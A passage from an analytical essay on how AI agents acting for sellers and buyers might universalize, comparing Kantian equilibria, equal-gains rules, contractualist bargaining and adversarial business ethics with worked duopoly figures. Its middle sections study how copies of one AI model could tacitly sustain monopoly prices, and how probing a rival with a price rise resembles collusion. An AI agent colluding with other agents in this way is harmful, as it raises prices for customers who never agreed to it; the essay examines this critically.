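The converse doesn't hold. Take a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 2.5 while the other gets nothing. Cooperation is stable among altruists who give each other a weight of 1/4, but universalizers behind the veil need a κ of at least 1/3 to sustain it. This is because they can consider defecting in both roles at once, while an altruist who already knows its role considers defecting only in that role.

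Alger and Weibull's evolutionary argument gives this approach little support in markets. In their theory, evolution favours a κ that matches how likely people are to meet others who share their preferences. They expect the same person to be quite moral with family and "quite selfish" in a large market. In one version of their model, no morality at all evolves between groups when people can see who belongs to which group. This prediction about people doesn't settle how anyone should design an agent, but a designer who wants agents to imagine themselves as the customer can't claim to be copying what evolution produced.

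### Changing everyone's action by the same amount

Roemer's alternative, which doesn't need a veil, is to compare changes instead of actions when people's situations differ. A fisher considering fishing 5% longer asks how she would like it if everyone fished 5% longer, however long each fishes now. In a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, nobody wants to scale everyone's effort up or down.

This solves the overfishing problem even when the fishers have different tastes and skills. If everyone's hours rise by the same percentage, each fisher's share of the catch stays the same. Someone who does a tenth of the work puts in a tenth of the extra hours and gets a tenth of the extra fish. She therefore takes into account how much an extra hour of work adds to the whole lake's catch, and works as many hours as an efficient plan would assign her.

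The same rule fails for hunters who share their catch equally. They need an additive version, in which a hunter who wants a two-hour nap asks how he would like it if everyone took a two-hour nap. If all n hunters work an extra hour, each gets 1/n of the meat from n extra hours, which again is the true return on one hour. Roemer proves that imagining everyone making the same change gives efficient results only when the group divides its product in proportion to work, equally, or by certain mixtures of the two. Each way of dividing the product has its own version of "the same change", so the right likeness relation depends on how people share. He concedes that the multiplicative and additive rules are "not natural" and recommends them as prescriptions, without claiming that societies already use them.

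Neither rule transfers easily to a sale. Suppose a seller asks for $70, a buyer offers $50, and they trade at the midpoint once the offer is at least as high as the asking price. If "the same change" means raising both numbers by 5%, the seller always wants more of it and the buyer always wants less. We could instead define it as equal concessions, so that the seller comes down by $10 when the buyer goes up by $10. Both would like that, and they would trade at $60. But if the seller had opened at $90, equal concessions of $20 would have led to a price of $70. The rule produces a deal, but the price favours whoever opened more aggressively.

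### Grillo's rule of equal gains

Roemer's rules can also leave someone worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Grillo (2026), in *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, shows this with an example of two people whose incomes are 1 and 3. Each decides how much to give to a public good, such as a shared garden, and keeps the rest. If they give Z in total, each person's payoff is Z times the money that person kept.

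In the Nash equilibrium, the richer player gives 1.5 and the poorer gives nothing. The poorer player's payoff is 1.5 (1.5 × 1) and the richer player's is 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5). This is inefficient because the payoffs add up to Z(4 − Z), which is largest when Z is 2.

If the players universalize by each choosing the sum it would want both to give, they disagree, because the poorer chooses 0.5 and the richer 1.5. If each instead chooses the share of income it would want both to give, they agree on one half, which brings Z to 2. Roemer's multiplicative rule leads to the same result, while his additive rule has no equilibrium here. The poorer player's payoff is now 1 and the richer player's is 3. The poorer player has lost a third of its Nash payoff by cooperating, so it has a reason to refuse.

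Grillo's solution is to define likeness by results. Actions count as alike when, taken together, they give every player the same gain over the Nash equilibrium. Each player then asks which action it would choose if the other always made the matching one. With z₁ for what the poorer player gives, the richer player's matching gift is

z₂ = 1 + ½√(1 + 8z₁ + 4z₁²)

If the poorer player gives 0.1, the richer gives about 1.68 and each gains 0.10. If the poorer gives 0.3, the richer gives about 1.97 and each gains 0.09. Because they always gain equally, both do best at the same point, where the poorer gives 0.1875 and the richer gives 1.8125.

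| How they decide | Poorer gives | Richer gives | Poorer's payoff | Richer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own interest (Nash) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Same share of income | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Equal gains | 0.1875 | 1.8125 | 1.625 | 2.375 |

(The equation has a second solution, in which both give too little and lose equally. Grillo sets it aside because both players prefer the first.)

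The rule needs a common unit for the two players' utilities, since otherwise "equal gain" has no meaning. If we measured the richer player's utility in units a tenth as large, its numbers would be ten times bigger, and the rule would give that player only a tenth of the poorer player's gain, about 0.023 compared with 0.227 in the original units. Companies can use money as the unit, but a dollar may not mean the same to a landlord and a tenant.

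Grillo's other version avoids this comparison. The players first agree on a target that is efficient and makes everyone better off. Actions are then alike if they take each player the same fraction of the way from the Nash payoffs to the target. This requires a meaningful scale for each player's own gains but no common unit. It works for any such target, however unequal, which suggests that the difficult step is agreeing on the target, before anyone universalizes. Grillo acknowledges that this agreement already takes some coordination. An agent that could choose the target itself could pick one that favoured its owner and present the result as everybody doing the same.

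Both versions also take the Nash outcome as the starting point. Grillo says that an equal division of the gains is more persuasive when that starting point is itself fair. A tenant with nowhere else to live might not consider the starting point fair.

### What selling at cost would take from the owners

These rules give very different advice to the two sellers in the duopoly example, whose selfish price was 1.473 and whose monopoly price was 1.925. Suppose a firm's agent imagines having an equal chance of being either owner or any of the 100 customers. By Laslier's result, it adds the rival's profit and the customers' surplus to its own profit, each with weight κ. If both firms do this while the customers shop as before, the price is

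p = 1 + (1 − κ)/(4·[1 − (1 + κ)s])

where s is again the fraction of customers who buy from each firm. The only difference from the formula for sellers who imagine only other sellers is the 1 − κ on top, where that formula had 1. It comes from counting the customers. The table gives our own calculations, and the last three columns refer to the price in the third.

| κ | Price if firms imagine only sellers | Price if they imagine every role | Joint profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
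|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.473 | 1.473 | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.711 | 1.435 | 41.4 | 75.1 | 116.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.890 | 1.314 | 30.4 | 86.7 | 117.1 |
| 1 | 1.925 | 1.000 | 0 | 117.6 | 117.6 |

Including the customers stops the drift towards the monopoly price, where total surplus is only 100.2. But at κ = 1 it requires both firms to sell at cost. Compared with selfish pricing, the owners lose all 44.6 of their profit and the customers gain 46.1, so total surplus rises by only about 1.5. The owners lose roughly 30 in profit for each unit of extra surplus. The model also leaves out fixed costs, and a real firm that earned nothing above the cost of each unit couldn't pay its rent.

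We can call this a needless sacrifice, meaning a loss that an agent imposes on its owner when the parties together gain little or nothing from it. Somebody may still want the transfer, perhaps because the customers are poor and the owners are rich. But that reason depends on a view about who should have the money, and owners wouldn't expect their pricing software to act on such a view.

The sacrifice is worse when only one firm makes it. If one agent sells at cost and its selfish rival responds with its most profitable price, about 1.32, the first owner loses its entire profit of 22.3. Customers gain 35, but total surplus falls from 116.1 to 113.4. The gap between the prices draws some customers to the product they like less, and on our figures this waste outweighs the benefit of the lower prices.

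Grillo's rule avoids the problem, since it never leaves anyone worse off than at the start. If the firms can only change their common price, any change from 1.473 hurts either them or their customers, so the price stays there. If the customers could also pay a fixed fee in advance, the firms would sell at cost and collect about 45.6 in total fees, which would leave each firm, and the customers as a group, about 0.5 better off than at the start.

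Adding up gains has the opposite weakness. When the price only moves money between the parties, as in the three-bidder auction, the total gives no reason to prefer competitive bids to very low ones. Grillo's rule rejects the low bids if the competitive outcome is the starting point, because they leave the seller worse off than that outcome. So the seller's protection comes from the choice of starting point, not from imagining every party.

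### Asking what everyone would agree to

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a design programme for this view. Its first author, Sydney Levine, also led the fishing experiments. Contractualism holds that people with different aims should follow the terms they would accept in a fair negotiation. In the paper's version, everyone who joins an agreement must expect to do better than under their best alternative, and the agreement must be free of deception, manipulation and coercion.

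Real negotiation takes a lot of time and resources, so Levine and colleagues propose that AI systems approximate it with less demanding methods. An agent could simulate the bargain the affected people would strike, or follow a rule that earlier bargains produced. They describe universalization as another shortcut, which replaces the negotiation with the assumption that everyone follows one policy. On this account, asking "what if everyone did this?" is a quick way to estimate what everyone would accept, and an agent should switch to a more careful method when the estimate is likely to be wrong.

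One way they formalize the ideal is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. (This makes sense only for agreements under which nobody loses, because two losses multiply to a positive number.) Maximizing the product determines a price, which maximizing the sum of gains does not. If the item costs the seller 20 and is worth 100 to the buyer, the product at price p is (p − 20)(100 − p), which is largest at 60. But if the buyer could get the same item elsewhere for 40, the buyer's gain would be only 40 − p, and the product would be largest at 30, half the price for a buyer with no alternative. A critic could say that this builds bargaining power into a supposedly moral standard. Levine and colleagues allow for other standards, such as terms that nobody could reasonably reject, though these are harder to calculate.

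The agent then chooses the method with the highest expected product of gains, minus a penalty for the computation the method uses. Subtracting the penalty makes the choice depend on the units of utility, a problem the Nash solution avoids. Doubling the numbers on one person's utility scale doesn't change which price maximizes the product, but it doubles the product, which makes methods that need more computation look more worthwhile. The formula therefore needs some way to weigh utilities against computation.

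Levine and colleagues tested models on 240 cases they wrote about situations an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a collaborator it can't contact. In half of the cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. Models that simulated a bargain got nearly all the cases right but wrote the most text. Models told to follow rules wrote little but did badly when breaking the rule would benefit everyone. Models told to choose a method first fell in between, and this approach helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most. The researchers decided the right answers themselves, based on what a simulated bargain would recommend, so the high score for simulated bargaining mainly shows that models can follow that instruction. The cases also depend on whether someone would waive a rule, which is easier to judge than how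 much of a gain a seller should keep.

An owner might object that it hired an agent to negotiate, not to decide what everyone deserves. Levine and colleagues would reply that the agent should be "reasonably steerable". It pursues its owner's aims, but it shouldn't do others severe or permanent harm, or prevent their agents from achieving their goals. Those limits seem acceptable, but it is less clear how the rule against blocking other agents' goals applies to a sale, where the seller's agent wants a high price and the buyer's agent wants a low one.

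Another objection is that a simulated customer can't walk away. The seller's agent writes both sides of the conversation, and it has an interest in finding that the customer agrees. Levine and colleagues suggest that separate AI debaters could represent the different parties, with a human committee to accept or reject the result, and that agents should consult the actual people when the stakes are high enough. These steps would help a company write a general policy, but they are too slow for a routine sale. Even two honest agents can simulate different bargains. If the seller's agent believes the buyer has no alternative, it will conclude that both would agree on 60. A buyer's agent that knows about the offer of 40 will conclude that they would agree on 30, and the two agents will then have to bargain for real.

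## Third view: imagine only agents whose choices are tied to one's own

Suppose one of the two sellers in the logit duopoly universalizes over all sellers and charges the monopoly price of 1.925, while its rival maximizes profit. The rival's best reply is a price of about 1.66. By our calculation, the universalizing seller then earns 20.1, compared with 22.3 if both were selfish, and the rival earns 41.2. Customers also lose, because both prices are higher than the 1.473 that two selfish sellers would charge.

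On the third view, the seller's mistake was to imagine a change in its rival's price that was never going to happen. An agent should imagine others acting as it does only if their choices are tied to its own, and should take everyone else's behaviour as given. A seller with no such ties imagines only its own price changing, so it behaves like any selfish firm.

### Superrationality and the twin

Douglas Hofstadter argued in a 1983 column for *Scientific American* that selfish players could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma just by thinking about how the others think. If reasoning leads me to cooperate, it will lead every equally rational player to cooperate too, so I only need to compare everyone cooperating with everyone defecting. He called this superrationality.

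Istrate points out that Hofstadter's reasoning leads to the same mathematics as Roemer's theory but has a different justification. Hofstadter's player relies on a belief about the others and is mistaken if that belief is false. A Kantian, as Long (2016) stresses in *The Impacts of Other-Regarding Preferences and Ethical Choice on Environmental Outcomes*, asks what would happen if others acted likewise, without necessarily expecting them to.

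Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a starker case to explain functional decision theory. In their twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory, which considers only what an act causes, recommends defecting, because the agent's choice doesn't causally affect its twin's and defecting pays $1,000 more either way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that both players run the same reasoning and so will make the same choice. They conclude that the agent should cooperate, because each player gets more when both cooperate than when both defect.

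An agent could also cooperate because its own choice is good evidence of what the twin will do. With an exact twin the two arguments agree, but they can give different answers when something else explains why the choices match. Two ice-cream sellers whose agents read the same weather forecast will often change their prices together. But once an agent has read the forecast, raising its price gives it little evidence of what the rival will charge, and would not make the rival charge more. So a long record of prices moving together is weak evidence of the tie this view requires. The agent has to know whether the rival would have chosen differently if the agent's own reasoning had reached a different conclusion.

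The tie doesn't have to be certain. If each seller can charge only 1.473 or 1.925, the higher price gives the better expected profit when the rival has more than about a 69% chance of matching whichever price the seller picks. The κ of homo moralis can also be read as the probability that the rival is a copy. If a rival that isn't a copy charges y, the formula (1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x) is the owner's expected profit from charging x. An agent can maximize it without any moral concern, as long as it has the probability right.

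### Regan's willing partners

People can also coordinate with others who don't think like them at all. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, starts from a problem for utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences for everyone. The essay *Co-operative Utilitarianism* recounts his example of two people, Whiff and Poof, who can each push a button. The outcome is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. When neither pushes, each has done the best they could given what the other did, but together they have missed the best outcome.

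Telling everyone to push would fix this only if both agents obeyed. If Poof will not push no matter what Whiff does, Whiff should not push either, since not pushing then yields 6 instead of 0. Regan therefore has each agent first find out who else is willing and able to cooperate in producing the best consequences, and then do its part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside the group will behave. Regan credits the economist Roy Harrod with an earlier version, on which people should follow a practice that others neglect only if the conscientious few can do enough good by themselves to justify the burden.

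The philosopher Jonathan Harrison objected that Harrod's idea was either circular or self-contradictory. It can seem circular because each agent's willingness to cooperate may depend on the other's. Regan spends two difficult chapters arguing that agents can escape the circle. But he is concerned with what happens when people do what his theory requires, which includes identifying their partners correctly. He says relatively little about how to identify them in practice, which would be most of the task for a pricing agent facing an unfamiliar rival.

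Willingness and likeness are therefore different reasons for including an agent. An agent running completely different software may be willing to do its part when others do theirs, while a copy of me may be unwilling, in which case both copies defect. Ordinary commercial reciprocity differs from both because it doesn't require universalizing anything. If a rival has promised to match any price I set, I can predict its response and maximize profit in the usual way.

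Regan also differs from Hofstadter, Yudkowsky and Soares on whose welfare counts. His cooperators aim at the best consequences for everyone, including people outside their group. Suppose one of them faces a profit-maximizing rival in the duopoly and, given the rival's price, chooses the price that maximizes total surplus. On our figures it charges 1.40 and the rival charges 1.44. It earns 20.7, so its owner gives up 1.6, and total surplus rises from 116.1 to 116.5. When only one seller sold at cost, total surplus fell to 113.4. If both sellers were Regan's cooperators, however, the best plan would be for both to sell at cost, and their owners would earn nothing.

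### Long's two kinds of Kantian firm

Most markets would contain both agents that universalize and agents that don't. Long's 2016 chapter on oligopoly calls these "Kantian" and "Nashian" firms and defines two equilibria for markets that contain both. In an exclusive Kant-Nash equilibrium, a Kantian firm imagines only the other Kantian firms changing their output as it does. In an inclusive one, it imagines every firm doing so, even though the Nashian firms won't.

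Grafton, Kompas and Long (2017), in *A brave new world?*, generalize the idea by giving each player a set of "co-movers", the players it supposes would scale their activity up or down with its own. A Nashian's only co-mover is itself. When the Kantians are one another's co-movers and nobody else's, they behave as if they had merged into a single player.

An example of our own shows how much the choice matters. Three firms produce the same good at no cost, and the price is 120 minus their total output. Each Kantian firm asks whether it would like all the firms it has in mind to change their output by the same percentage.

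| Firms | Output of A and B, each | Output of C | Price | Profit of A and B, each | Profit of C | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Nashian | 30 | 30 | 30 | 900 | 900 | 4,050 |
| A and B exclusive Kantians, C Nashian | 20 | 40 | 40 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| A and B inclusive Kantians, C Nashian | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| All Kantian | 20 | 20 | 60 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,800 |

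The inclusive Kantians lose the whole market to C. As long as A and B produce anything, total output is above 60, the most profitable amount for the industry, so they keep wishing that everybody would cut back. They cut and C expands, until A and B produce nothing. If production costs rose with output, they would cut back only part of the way. The result also depends on the likeness relation. If A and B imagined C producing the same number of units as they do, instead of changing its output by the same percentage, they would each produce 20, as in the exclusive case.

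The exclusive Kantians avoid this outcome, but they still earn less than they would if all three firms were selfish. That is awkward for the third view, because A and B have done exactly what it recommends. Neither imagines C following them, and given that C produces 40, no common output would earn them more than 800 each. They earn less because C expects them to hold back and so produces more. Long's chapter cites earlier work on the same problem in mergers, where firms that combine can lose out because their rivals expand.

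When firms compete on price, the independent rival's reaction helps the tied firms. In our logit model with a third identical seller added, three selfish sellers charge 1.37 and earn 12.0 each. If two of them are tied, those two charge 1.54 and earn 14.6 each, while the independent seller raises its price to 1.43 and earns 18.0. Long reports in his review that Kantian firms competing on price can earn more than Nashian ones. In our model, the tied sellers earn more than they would if all three were selfish, but less than the independent seller. Customers lose from this, with consumer surplus falling from 91.1 to 78.7.

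The results are more favourable to Kantians when the group shares a public good. Long's review describes work by Ghosh and Long in which Nashians do better than Kantians in a game of voluntary contributions, though the gap narrows as the proportion of Kantians grows. Grafton and colleagues find that both types of country do better in a climate game when more countries are Kantian. But Kantians can still lose out by imagining the wrong group. Lamprecht (2025), in *Group Size, Kant-Nash Interaction, and Public Goods*, shows that inclusive Kantians can end up worse off when a Nashian joins their community, even though the newcomer contributes. The Kantians imagine the cost of the public good spread over one more person, so it looks cheaper to them than it is.

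According to Long, Kantians don't switch sides because utility isn't the only thing they care about. That may be true of a person who takes her beer cans home from the beach, but it offers little reassurance to an owner whose agent keeps losing money to a selfish rival.

### How Kant-Q fares against a defector

Bharadwaj and colleagues admit that Kant-Q has this weakness. An agent learns only from rounds in which everybody took the same action, so if its rival always defects, it never learns what cooperation is worth. Its estimate for cooperating stays at the random value it started with, and its behaviour can depend on that value.

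Bharadwaj and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and discounts future rewards by 0.9 a round, so mutual defection forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Their agents started with estimates between 0 and 1. By our calculation, such an agent would eventually learn to defect against a constant defector, because its estimate for defecting would climb to 10. But if its estimate for cooperating had started at 15, its estimate for defecting would climb only to 1 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.5. Apart from its random exploration, the agent would then cooperate forever and get nothing in those rounds.

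The researchers suggest testing whether the other agents are Kantian and falling back on a best response if they aren't, which would turn Kant-Q into something like Regan's procedure. They don't say what the test should be, and there may be no time for one in a single encounter. A seller that expects to meet the same rival every month could try the high price once. If the rival stays at 1.473, the seller loses 10.5 in profit. If the rival turns out to be a copy and both keep the high price, each gains 11.4 a month compared with selfish pricing. An owner might consider that a good bet, but raising a price to see whether a competitor will follow is also how firms try to collude without talking.

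### Copies of one model among the sellers

Suppose the two sellers run copies of the same AI model, with the same instructions and information. Each can infer that the other will choose the same price it does. If they care only about their owners' profit, both charge 1.925. Under the third view, the agents each seller should imagine are then the same ones that would form a cartel.

The table compares this case with the alternatives, using our own figures for the duopoly.

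| What the first seller assumes | What the rival is | Prices | First seller's profit | Rival's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival will match it | A copy | 1.925 and 1.925 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 32.7 |
| The rival will match it | A selfish seller | 1.925 and 1.66 | 20.1 | 41.2 | 45.7 |
| The rival's price is independent | A selfish seller | 1.473 and 1.473 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 71.5 |

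If an agent correctly believes that the rival will match a price increase, its owner won't be the only seller to raise prices. But customers are worse off than if the belief were false, because both sellers then charge more. The belief is about how the sellers' choices are connected, and high prices harm customers however the sellers came to choose them.

The tie also removes a cartel's usual need for threats or monitoring. A copy that considers undercutting can predict that the other copy is considering it too, and that they would end up sharing the market at a lower price.

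In real deployments, rival firms would often give their agents different instructions and private cost data, and the agents may have different histories with their customers. Bharadwaj and colleagues note that even the Kant-Q agents, which run the same algorithm, are not exact copies, because they start with different random tables. Small differences in wording may also matter, since Samoylenko found in *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems* that results with language models were sensitive to how the Kantian agent was specified.

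Agents that reason alike can also fail to coordinate when several answers are equally good. If three copies choose independently at random between two equally good prices, all three will match only a quarter of the time. Istrate proves that the loss from this kind of miscoordination can be very large, and that the possible loss grows with the number of players or equally good actions. A shared random seed would solve the problem, as it did for Kant-Q.

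The choices of the agents' owners can also be tied together. Lee, Wang and Wu (2025), in *Hiring Biased Managers*, compare owners who choose their managers selfishly with owners who ask which type of manager they would want every owner to hire. The universalizing owners hire more conservative managers and earn more. In the standard linear model of demand, the paper's formulas give them exactly the profit each firm would earn in a cartel. The paper is about human managers, but firms could choose pricing agents in the same way, by asking which agent they would want the whole industry to buy, and the agents themselves might then never universalize.

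### Copies on both sides of a deal

If the same model serves a buyer and a seller, the tied group can include both sides, and there is less danger of a cartel. Suppose an item costs the seller 20 and is worth 100 to the buyer, so a sale creates a gain of 80. Each agent can either hold out for 60 of this gain or settle, which gets it half if the other also settles and 20 if the other holds out. If both hold out, there is no sale. An agent does best by holding out if it expects the other to settle, but it will settle if it expects the other to do whatever it does. Two copies that expect this of each other trade at a price of 60, and each owner gains 40.

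This works only if holding out as a seller and holding out as a buyer count as the same choice. Shared code doesn't guarantee that, because a program can give different answers to different inputs, and one agent has instructions to sell while the other has instructions to buy. The seller's agent might prefer their common program to hold out when selling and settle when buying, which would give the seller 60. The buyer's agent would prefer the reverse. Identical programs could follow either policy. A milder version of this problem arises in the work of Bharadwaj and colleagues. When agents see a situation from their own perspectives, one policy can tell them to do different things, and Kant-Q's table of common actions can't represent such a policy. Bharadwaj and colleagues call universalizing policies "the main open direction" for further work.

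Istrate describes a procedure that would help when each player in a game prefers a different one of two joint outcomes. Both players flip a coin, and they choose one outcome if the coins differ and the other if they match. Neither can bias the result as long as the other's coin is fair and neither flip is revealed until both are made. A buyer's copy and a seller's copy could use this to choose between prices of 40 and 80, which would give each owner 40 on average. But somebody still has to choose the two prices, and a pair such as 60 and 100 would favour the seller.

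Ties on both sides could also make each side more powerful without uniting the two. If one model shops for all 100 customers in the duopoly, its copies might work out that they could force the sellers to give in by all refusing to pay more than 1.10. Copies acting for the sellers could hold out in the same way. Any customers who shopped for themselves or used another company's model would belong to neither group.

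### What a defender could reply

A defender of the third view can say that it is meant to correct a mistake about what will happen if the agent acts, not to settle what the agent should care about. An agent with decent aims needs correct predictions as much as a greedy one does. This seems right, and it fits the separation between whose conduct to imagine and whose welfare to count. But a seller can't use the view to set a price until someone has decided how much the customers matter. The tied sellers charge the monopoly price if only the owners matter, but follow Regan and sell at cost if everyone matters equally.

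The defender might prefer to break the ties between the agents' choices. Rival firms could buy their agents from different developers, or a developer could train separate versions for competitors. That would make it harder for the agents to sustain a cartel, but also harder for them to save a fishery. It might not work, since models from different companies could still reason in similar ways.

A designer could instead tell each seller's agent to treat its rival's price as fixed, even when it knows the rival is a copy. The copies would then arrive at 1.473, the ordinary competitive price in this model. A strict follower of functional decision theory would object that this instruction makes the agent reason from a false premise. The designer could reply that the instruction is a rule about how to compete, which the agent can follow without believing that its rival is independent. Each owner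 would earn 11.4 less than at the monopoly price, but no less than against an ordinary selfish rival.

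## Fourth view: bargain for the owner and universalize only the rules

Telling a seller's agent to treat its rival's price as fixed is already a version of the fourth view. The agent presses its owner's interest, as a salesman or a lawyer would, and doesn't ask what would happen if every seller charged what it charges. Someone else, perhaps a legislator or the agent's designer, asks what would happen if all the agents on both sides of the market worked under the same rules. The agent does the best it can for its owner within those rules.

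### Why sellers should leave their own dilemma unsolved

The philosopher Joseph Heath makes the strongest case for this view in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007). He thinks much of everyday morality exists to get people out of situations where each person's self-interest leaves everyone worse off. A subway rider who leaves a newspaper on the seat saves a walk to the trash can, but if every rider does it, they all travel in a dirty car. Asking "how would I like it if others did that?" is a good way to stop littering.

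Competition is a dilemma of the same kind, but one we create deliberately. If every runner trains for three hours a day, the most talented one probably still wins, and the runners as a group have given up that time for nothing. They would be better off agreeing not to train, but we let them compete because spectators enjoy the result. Price competition leaves firms worse off in the same way, and we allow it because customers benefit. Heath therefore doesn't want a gas station owner to apply the golden rule to the station across the street before cutting prices.

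He adds that prices carry information to people who never buy the product. When a cartel keeps a price high, the product looks scarcer than it is. Investors put money into making more of it, and customers switch to substitutes they like less.

On the first view, the two sellers in the duopoly fail to cooperate unless they both charge the monopoly price of 1.925. Heath thinks that failure makes the market useful to everyone else.

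He still thinks some ways of competing are wrong. In 1994, shortly after Hungary privatized its food industry, paprika makers were grinding old paint, much of it lead-based, into the spice to improve its colour. Honest producers were at a disadvantage, so the practice spread until officials had to pull all the paprika in the country from the shelves. The paprika makers were competing, but in a way that harmed the people competition is supposed to serve.

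Heath's main rule is that firms should not exploit market failures, such as a customer's ignorance of a defect or the chance to shift costs onto neighbours. They should obey the spirit of regulations as well as the letter, and not lobby against rules that would correct a market failure. A manager may pursue profit alone, provided that the means are consistent with the market's purpose, which allows hard bargaining but not deception.

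These duties go well beyond obeying the law, which Heath calls "a blunt instrument". But they are hard to apply where competition is already imperfect. He counts taking advantage of market power among the main kinds of unethical conduct, and even the selfish sellers in the duopoly do this, since they charge 1.473 for something that costs 1 to make. A strict reading of the rule would have them sell at cost, as a fully Kantian agent would if it imagined itself in every role, while a loose reading may allow even 1.925. Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, object more generally that Heath's approach is either too demanding or not demanding enough in real markets. The most workable reading is probably that a seller may use the market position it has, but may not raise prices by weakening the rivalry itself.

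Heath himself points out a second difficulty. Once a market fails in one respect, making it more competitive in another doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each unit sold in the duopoly also does some damage to people who neither make nor buy it. The monopoly price cuts sales from 94.3 to 73.0. By our calculation, if the damage is more than about 0.75 a unit, the higher price leaves society better off overall. A tax on the damage would be a better remedy, since it wouldn't rely on sellers to judge when a cartel is in the public interest. But without such a tax, the rule "compete" gives the worse result at that level of damage.

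### How the description decides the answer

"Every seller holds its price up" and "every agent competes for its owner, honestly and lawfully" could both describe a policy that a seller's agent follows, but they do differently on an every-party test. Someone with an equal chance of being either owner or any of the 100 customers in the duopoly can expect a gain of about 0.98 if the sellers hold the price at 1.925, and about 1.14 if they compete.

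Selling at cost does slightly better still, at about 1.15, so a defender of the fourth view needs a reason to prefer competition. One good reason is that costs can change. Suppose the first seller finds a way to make each unit for 0.90 instead of 1. If both sellers must sell at cost, its owner earns nothing before or after the discovery, and so has no financial reason to look for savings. The table shows what happens if they compete, again using our own figures.

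| Unit costs of the two sellers | Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.473 and 1.473 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 71.5 |
| 0.90 and 1.00 | 1.411 and 1.447 | 26.1 | 19.7 | 75.7 |
| 0.90 and 0.90 | 1.381 and 1.381 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 80.3 |

The first seller gains 3.8 from its discovery, and the second then has a reason to catch up. Once it does, each owner has kept only about 0.8, while their customers have gained 8.8. As with the runners' training, each owner makes the effort to get ahead of the other, and outsiders get most of the benefit.

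So the competitive rule can pass, but much depends on its wording, as it did with John's fishing hook. Applbaum (1998) notes in *Are Lawyers Liars?* that this difficulty in describing acts is well known to philosophers. An agent that holds its price at 1.925 could say it follows the rule "every agent earns its owner as much as the law allows", which sounds much like the competitive rule. But if the law doesn't forbid two sellers from separately arriving at a high price, this wording permits both 1.473 and 1.925.

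A designer can close this gap by having the rule require each agent to treat its rival's price as fixed, which leaves only 1.473. More generally, designers should judge a rule by everything it allows, because an agent working for its owner will look for the most profitable action that fits the wording.

The word "honestly" needs the same care. In the earlier example, the item costs the seller 20 and is worth 100 to the buyer. Suppose the buyer's agent falsely claims that its owner will pay no more than 50, and the seller's agent falsely claims that its owner will take no less than 70. The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers treat such statements as a normal part of negotiation, not as false statements of fact. Applbaum thinks this just relabels lying, and asks why anyone would make the claims if nobody took them seriously.

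The every-party test supports him here. If every agent misstates its owner's limit, the claims carry no information, and a sale worth 80 falls through when both sides stick to them. If every agent keeps the limit to itself, each owner still has a loyal negotiator and nobody has to discount false claims. Bargaining can still break down, but silence seems a better rule than bluffing, even where a professional code allows both.

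### Can an agent do for its owner what the owner may not do?

In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) asks whether a role such as lawyer or campaign strategist can make it permissible to harm people in ways that would otherwise be wrong. He thinks it usually can't. To show why, he describes two imaginary countries. In Badland, people cheat and manipulate one another for their own benefit. In Roland, the same cheating goes on, but everybody does it for a client and is also somebody else's client. The people of Roland are proud of their loyalty, but their victims are no better off than those in Badland.

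A market full of AI agents could easily resemble Roland. Each agent would faithfully serve its owner, and no owner would have personally deceived anyone. Applbaum answers that a promise to wrong a third party has no moral force, whether a contract killer or a "contract liar" makes it. If a landlord may not hide a damp wall from a tenant, neither may the landlord's agent.

He also doubts that conduct is good just because it is part of a good system. Anyone defending an adversarial system has to explain how one-sided conduct leads to a good result, and then show that the conditions for this hold. Price cuts are easy to explain, since customers move to the cheaper seller, but there is no comparable mechanism for misleading advertisements. Even when a system works well overall, legislators may be right to permit something that a decent person in the system would not do.

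Heath accepts part of this. Drawing on Applbaum, he says that undercutting a rival harms the rival, but that the benefit to others outweighs the harm. Applbaum also asks for a reason that the harmed person could reasonably accept. He finds the most promising one in fair play, the principle that people who willingly benefit from a shared scheme should also bear its burdens. This principle works quite well for a rival seller, who wins customers by cutting prices and can hardly complain when somebody else does the same, but less well for a tenant who has nowhere else to live and never chose to take part.

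The same issue arises in Heath's later work. In *Ethics for Capitalists*, a review of Heath's book of the same name, Pouryousefi (2023) explains that Heath justifies markets on the grounds that people could agree to accept more inequality, and some exemptions from ordinary morality, in return for a more productive economy. Pouryousefi objects that Heath assumes this agreement more than he demonstrates it. Heath could appeal to good consequences alone, but he would then give up the claim that the rules are acceptable to each person who lives under them.

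### When loyal agents leave every owner worse off

Rules never cover everything, and where they don't, people who are each loyal to their own side can all end up worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed this with two strangers who each have four children in mortal danger. They can't communicate, and each can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. If both save their own, two children live, but if both save the other's, six do. Saving their own child is the best each parent can do for their own family, yet when both do it, each family loses three children instead of one.

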